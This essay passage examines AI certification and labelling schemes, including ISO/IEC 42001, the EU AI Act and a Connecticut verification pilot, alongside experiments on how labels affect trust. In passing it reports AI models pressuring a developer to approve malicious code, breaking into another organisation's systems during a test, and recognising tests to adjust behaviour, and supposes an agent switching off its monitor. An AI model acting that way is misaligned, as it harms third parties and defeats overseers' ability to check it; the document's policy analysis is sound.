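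On the other hand, there are few leading AI developers, so a checker could examine each one in detail, whereas a certifier who visits 20 of a cooperative's 400 farms can easily miss the cheats. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, covering the risk from AI agents inside their companies. But a checker with only four subjects loses a quarter of them if one company stops cooperating, which may make it reluctant to offend any of them.

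AI buyers are often companies, which weakens the analogy with supermarket shoppers. A bank that spends millions on AI can read a 186-page risk report, run its own tests and insist on contract terms, rather like a roaster who buys coffee by the tonne. This expertise may be worth more than a label when a check is possible but expensive. It helps little when no reliable check is known, since the bank's experts have no better test than the developer's.

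The harm may also fall on people who bought nothing. Hugging Face was not involved in OpenAI's test, and neither was the developer whom Claude Mythos 5 pressured to approve malicious code. The analogy with eco-labels is strong here, because the benefits of labeled products also go largely to others, such as dolphins in tuna fisheries and villagers downstream of coffee farms. Some buyers pay for these benefits, though the shop experiment suggests that they won't pay much.

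This weakens the last step of the argument even if someone invents a perfect test. Suppose a failure would cost the customer $1 million and everyone else $1 billion, and that choosing system A over system B reduces the probability of failure by 1 in 1,000. A customer who considers only its own losses will pay at most $1,000 extra for A, because it doesn't count the $1 million benefit to everyone else, who have no part in the choice.

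## Certificates and labels for AI systems

A company can already get a certificate for its AI, even though nobody knows how to check reliably whether an AI system is aligned. The certificate may cover the company's procedures, the behaviour of one product, or both. If the company sells software that ranks job applicants, an auditor of procedures would ask who is responsible for finding bias and what they do about it. An auditor of behaviour would run applications through the software to see whether it ranked women below equally qualified men.

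### What the schemes check

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, requires an organisation to assign responsibility for its AI, assess risks, keep records and correct the problems it finds. The certificate applies to the organisation rather than to a product, so a firm with a sound system for finding and fixing bias could pass while its software was still biased. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it held such a certificate. A year later, one of its Claude models broke into another organisation's systems during a test. This did not contradict the certificate, which covers the company's procedures rather than how its models behave.

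CertifAIEd assesses particular AI products for transparency, accountability, bias and privacy. It belongs to IEEE, the engineers' association that also writes the Wi-Fi standards.

The Swiss Digital Initiative, a foundation in Geneva, awards its Digital Trust Label to digital services such as apps, whether or not they use AI. An outside auditor checks security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Fair treatment includes telling users when an algorithm makes a decision about them. Like an organic seal, this label is meant for consumers.

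The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, to carry out a conformity assessment before selling them. The assessment covers the system's data, documentation, accuracy, cybersecurity and arrangements for human oversight. For most uses, including hiring, providers do the assessment themselves. An outside body must assess some biometric systems, as well as AI in products that already required outside assessment, such as medical devices.

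Under the original Act, these duties were to start in August 2026 for high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses like hiring, and to August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products. A hiring program on sale today may therefore not have gone through the assessment.

The last scheme in the table is a pilot that starts in October 2027.

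| Scheme | What it mainly covers | Who assesses | Tests alignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's procedures | A certifier the company hires | No |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | One product, against ethical criteria | An outside assessor | No |
| Digital Trust Label | One digital service | An outside auditor | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | One system and the procedures behind it | Usually the provider | No |
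| Connecticut pilot | A model's safeguards against named harms | One of up to five approved organisations | Only if a verifier proposes a way to measure it |

The EU comes closest to addressing alignment in its separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice under those rules agree to assess the risk of humans losing control of a model. But they report to regulators and get no mark to show customers.

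### Connecticut lets verifiers propose the test

Connecticut's legislature passed its pilot twice in 2026. The first version was section 33 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026). A second bill, HB 5222, replaced it with similar text and later dates. The bill-tracking service FastDemocracy (2026) lists that bill as Public Act 26-100. The legislature's research office, OLR (2026), explains how the current version works.

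The state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five "independent verification organisations", which will assess AI models' safeguards against personal injury, property damage, privacy violations and other harms. Each applicant names the risks it intends to cover and, for each one, proposes an acceptable level, a way to measure it, a target and a method for checking that models keep meeting the target. For example, an applicant might propose that a chatbot should encourage self-harm in fewer than 1 in 100,000 test conversations.

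A verifier could also propose to check whether an AI agent switches off the program that monitors it. The verifier would have to choose a measurement and a target, and could only measure what the agent does in staged situations. The pilot thus allows verifiers to propose checks for alignment but does not settle how to test it.

Developers don't have to take part. The main benefit for those who do is that they can use the verification as evidence if someone sues them for an injury or property damage that a verified model caused. It counts only for the specific harm the verifier checked, and not if the developer acted recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored a correction the verifier had asked for. Developers can't use it in cases brought by the attorney general or a state agency.

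The pilot has some safeguards that many product labels lack. Verifiers must have a procedure for reassessing a verified model when its developer makes a material change, such as to its training data or intended use, which suits products that change every few months. The state can also withdraw a verifier's approval if a model it passed causes the harm that verification was supposed to prevent and the verifier's methods were at fault. But the state can do this only after the harm has occurred, and a rare failure may not happen while the pilot is running.

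The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it begins, and approving verifiers will take up some of that time. The pilot runs until March 2031. Fathom, a group that campaigns for this kind of verification, says Connecticut is the second US state to advance it.

### Why Wi-Fi is the wrong model

A phone that doesn't follow the Wi-Fi standard can't connect to a router. Customers would return it within a day, so manufacturers follow the standard without an inspector making them. But a program that ranks job applicants runs just as well if its developer collected the training data without permission.

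Matus and Veale (2022), in *Certification Systems for Machine Learning*, argue that certifiers of AI should build on sustainability schemes. Prominent efforts to govern AI have centred on networking standards bodies such as IEEE, whose standards spread because devices have to work together. Machine learning doesn't benefit from that pressure, even though it is digital. Many of the properties people care about are credence properties, such as how a developer collected its data or how much carbon it emitted training a model. Sustainability schemes have had to enforce rules about such hidden properties from outside.

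They see a second similarity in the supply chains. Like a chocolate bar, an AI product may combine the work of many companies and of workers in poorer countries who have little power over the terms. The firm that sells the hiring program may have built it on another company's model and not know where the data came from. By this reasoning, an AI certificate needs something like the chain-of-custody records that follow certified coffee.

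Some parts of AI do resemble networking. Agents from different companies need a common format to exchange messages, and an agent that doesn't use it will be useless. But an agent can follow the format perfectly while doing something its user never wanted, so the argument holds despite this exception.

The comparison with eco-labels applies less well to alignment. An inspector can try to find out how a developer collected its data, but nobody in the supply chain knows for certain whether the model is aligned.

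### A proposal for tiers

In July 2026, the Digital Trust Council published *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), the fullest recent case for AI certification. The paper has 17 authors, from universities such as University College London and Cambridge, AI ethics organisations and the Council itself. The Council may hope for a role in certification, although the paper doesn't endorse any particular scheme.

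One argument for certifying AI companies starts from Akerlof's market for lemons, with careful AI companies in place of honest sellers. Investors, like customers, struggle to tell which companies are careful. In a 2026 survey of 56 people who work in venture capital, 73% expected companies that handle AI more responsibly to do better financially, but only 14% thought they themselves were good at assessing the risks.

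Publishing more information may not help a careful company. If it lists its system's weaknesses, regulators, competitors and people who might sue can use the list against it, while a rival that publishes little avoids that risk.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues rated ten existing instruments, from international principles to consumer labels, as strong, partial or none on several dimensions. The table shows three of these dimensions: attention to the system's real-world impact, assurance that someone has checked the claims, and a signal that buyers can use.

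| Instrument | Impact | Assurance | Market signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation and assessment tools | Partial | Partial | None |
| OECD principles and guidance | Partial | Partial | None |
| US government's NIST risk framework | Partial | Partial | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Partial | Strong | Partial |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | None | Strong | None |
| HELM Safety, a set of model tests | None | Partial | None |
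| Canada's impact assessment | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | Partial | Strong | Partial |
| Digital Trust Label | Partial | Strong | Strong |
| Companies' own toolkits | Partial | None | None |

None of the ten requires evidence that an AI system benefits the people it affects, and only the Digital Trust Label is rated "strong" for its market signal. The researchers based these ratings on their own judgement of published documents. The rating of "none" for ISO/IEC 42001 seems harsh, since a company can show its certificate to business customers. Companies use SOC 2, a data-security audit that Papakonstantinou and colleagues present as a success, in much the same way.

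The proposed solution is an independent certificate with several tiers. The lowest would use evidence that responsible companies already have, such as test results, monitoring logs and incident records. Higher tiers would require increasingly strong evidence that people are better off because of the AI system. The proposal is modeled on LEED, the building certification scheme whose four levels let an owner start low and see what to improve next.

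However, in the theoretical work on multi-tier eco-labels, a bronze level brings in new firms but also leads some that could earn gold to settle for bronze. Whether that would happen with AI is conjecture, since nobody knows what the tiers would cost developers.

Evidence of benefit also wouldn't distinguish an aligned system from one that only appears aligned, since both could do the same useful work and earn the top tier. Papakonstantinou and colleagues acknowledge that capable models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. They still argue that certification is feasible, because the leading AI companies already produce much of the evidence, which then needs to be standardised and verified by outsiders. This is plausible for incident records, but METR's reviewers found one leading company's evidence on alignment far from adequate to rule out a problem.

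In their view, perhaps the most practical objection is that buyers may not care enough, because price, convenience, speed and brand drive many decisions. They propose building the certificate into procurement rules, investors' checks, insurance prices and regulation. SOC 2 spread this way, after large companies began to require independent security audits from their suppliers. This is a reasonable answer, but it concedes much of the objection. If the certificate works only when insurers and purchasing departments insist on it, it isn't supported by consumers' demand for trustworthy AI.

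### Do labels change what users think or do?

Experiments on AI labels have produced conflicting results. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, 2023) reports 12 interviews and a representative survey of 302 people, in which a label increased trust in AI and willingness to use it, especially when more was at stake. Interviewees thought labels could ease their worries, particularly about privacy and data protection.

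Three experiments in *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) also found that a label raised trust and people's intention to use a system. A label that listed the principles behind it worked better than a plain one. The researchers recruited the 128 participants in the first experiment through social media and direct messages, so the sample may not represent typical users.

People who had seen a labelled system also trusted unlabelled ones less. This could push careful companies to get certified, but it could also harm a good system whose maker can't afford the audit. It also gives companies a reason to buy a label just to avoid losing trust, even if the label gives users very little information.

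*In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment in which seals generally didn't change trust in AI systems, though trust did rise among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had formally verified the system, but they understood those seals least.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property for every possible input, for example that it never recommends a risky portfolio to a cautious client. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a proof would impress investors. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much of it an adviser should invest. Each person got one of four advisers.

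| Adviser | Trust, from 1 to 5 | Feeling of knowing how the adviser works, from 1 to 5 | Average investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with no assurance | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 |
| Certified AI | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 |
| Formally verified AI | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 |
| Certified human | 3.27 | 3.25 | €59,696 |

The differences in trust and investment among the three AI advisers could easily be due to chance. People who got the verified AI did feel they knew more about how it worked than those who got the AI with no assurance, although they had seen only a short description. Learning later whether the investment had made or lost money affected participants' trust far more than any certificate had.

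The certificate may have had no effect because of how it was described. Participants read that certification did not ensure that the AI worked correctly, and those with the verified AI read a similar caveat about its processes. An honest description of what a certificate covers may remove much of its appeal, though the experiment didn't test this. An unfamiliar issuer doesn't explain the result, because the certificate came from TÜV, which Germans know from car inspections.

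A single word in a label can suggest more than it should. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. Using "trustworthy" rather than "reliable" didn't significantly change their judgements of particular driving scenarios, but it made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent. Nobody had tested the cars for benevolence, which is close to what alignment means.

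Warnings can also change opinions without changing behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to tell them what they wanted to hear. Labels warning of this tendency lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, but had little effect on how much its advice swayed people. A label that only identified the chatbot as an AI made no detectable difference.

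Accuracy figures may help users of AI systems more than seals do. In the simulated AI market of *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, showing each system's accuracy helped people enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. But even with full information, when participants could identify systems that were right 90% of the time, they handed over only about 58% of their decisions and lost around 20% of their potential earnings.

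None of these experiments compared sales of a real AI product with and without a label, as the coffee experiment did for coffee in 26 shops. They show that some labels change what people report about trust, but they don't show whether anyone would pay more for certified AI.

### What product labels suggest about these schemes

A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate chooses its certifier and pays for the audit. Good evidence from other fields, above all the experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat, shows that this can distort results. Nobody has repeated a random sample of AI audits, so the idea that AI auditors are as lenient as those in Gujarat is conjecture. Connecticut's first version had no rule on who pays the verifiers or assigns them to developers, and OLR describes none in the second, so developers will presumably choose and pay their own verifiers.

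The EU regulates coffee labels more strictly than hiring software in one respect. Since September 2026, a coffee company has needed independent monitoring to put a sustainability label on its packets, while the AI Act lets the seller of a hiring program assess its own product. The seller must still document its assessment. Authorities can demand the documents and impose fines, but these powers deter cheating only if the authorities check.

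A lenient certifier could enter most of these markets. Certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 share one standard but may differ in rigour, as certifiers of FSC forests do, and there is evidence that forest managers pay more for a lenient one. In Connecticut the standard can vary too, because each verifier proposes its own acceptable level of risk. A developer could pick whichever of the five verifiers is easiest to satisfy. The department can reject a weak proposal, and a lawyer for an injured customer would want to show a jury how weak the standard was. No one will know whether these checks are enough until the pilot has run.

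Anyone can also start a new label outside these schemes. The law reserves "organic" for certified food, but no comparable law reserves "trustworthy AI". The term is closer to "natural", which food sellers can use without certification.

Some evidence already suggests that people misread AI labels. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, showed 16 people, most of whom worked with AI, a label modelled on the EU's energy ratings for appliances. They liked its simplicity, and one compared using it to shopping for a washing machine. But another took "robustness", the label's term for resistance to deliberately altered inputs, to mean that the model rarely made things up. Nearly half worried that whoever issued the labels might not be objective. One feared bribery, and another recalled that companies had gamed organic labels.

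If people who work with AI misunderstand a label, ordinary customers probably will too. They might well think a certificate for a company's procedures promises that its AI is safe, much as many shoppers think organic food is healthier. No study has yet measured how often customers make this mistake with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

The EU's assessment has the strongest legal backing, because sellers of high-risk systems will have to carry it out whether or not customers care. Connecticut offers only a possible advantage in court, which will depend on how much weight juries give to a verification. The other three schemes rely mostly on customer demand. SOC 2 and the FSC's dispute with Asia Pulp & Paper are evidence that big buyers can make a voluntary certificate hard to refuse, and a bank or government department could do the same for AI by requiring one from every supplier. This would probably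 lead to many more certificates, but unless the buyer also asked who had chosen the auditor and what the audit covered, suppliers would have good reason to look for the easiest certificate to get.
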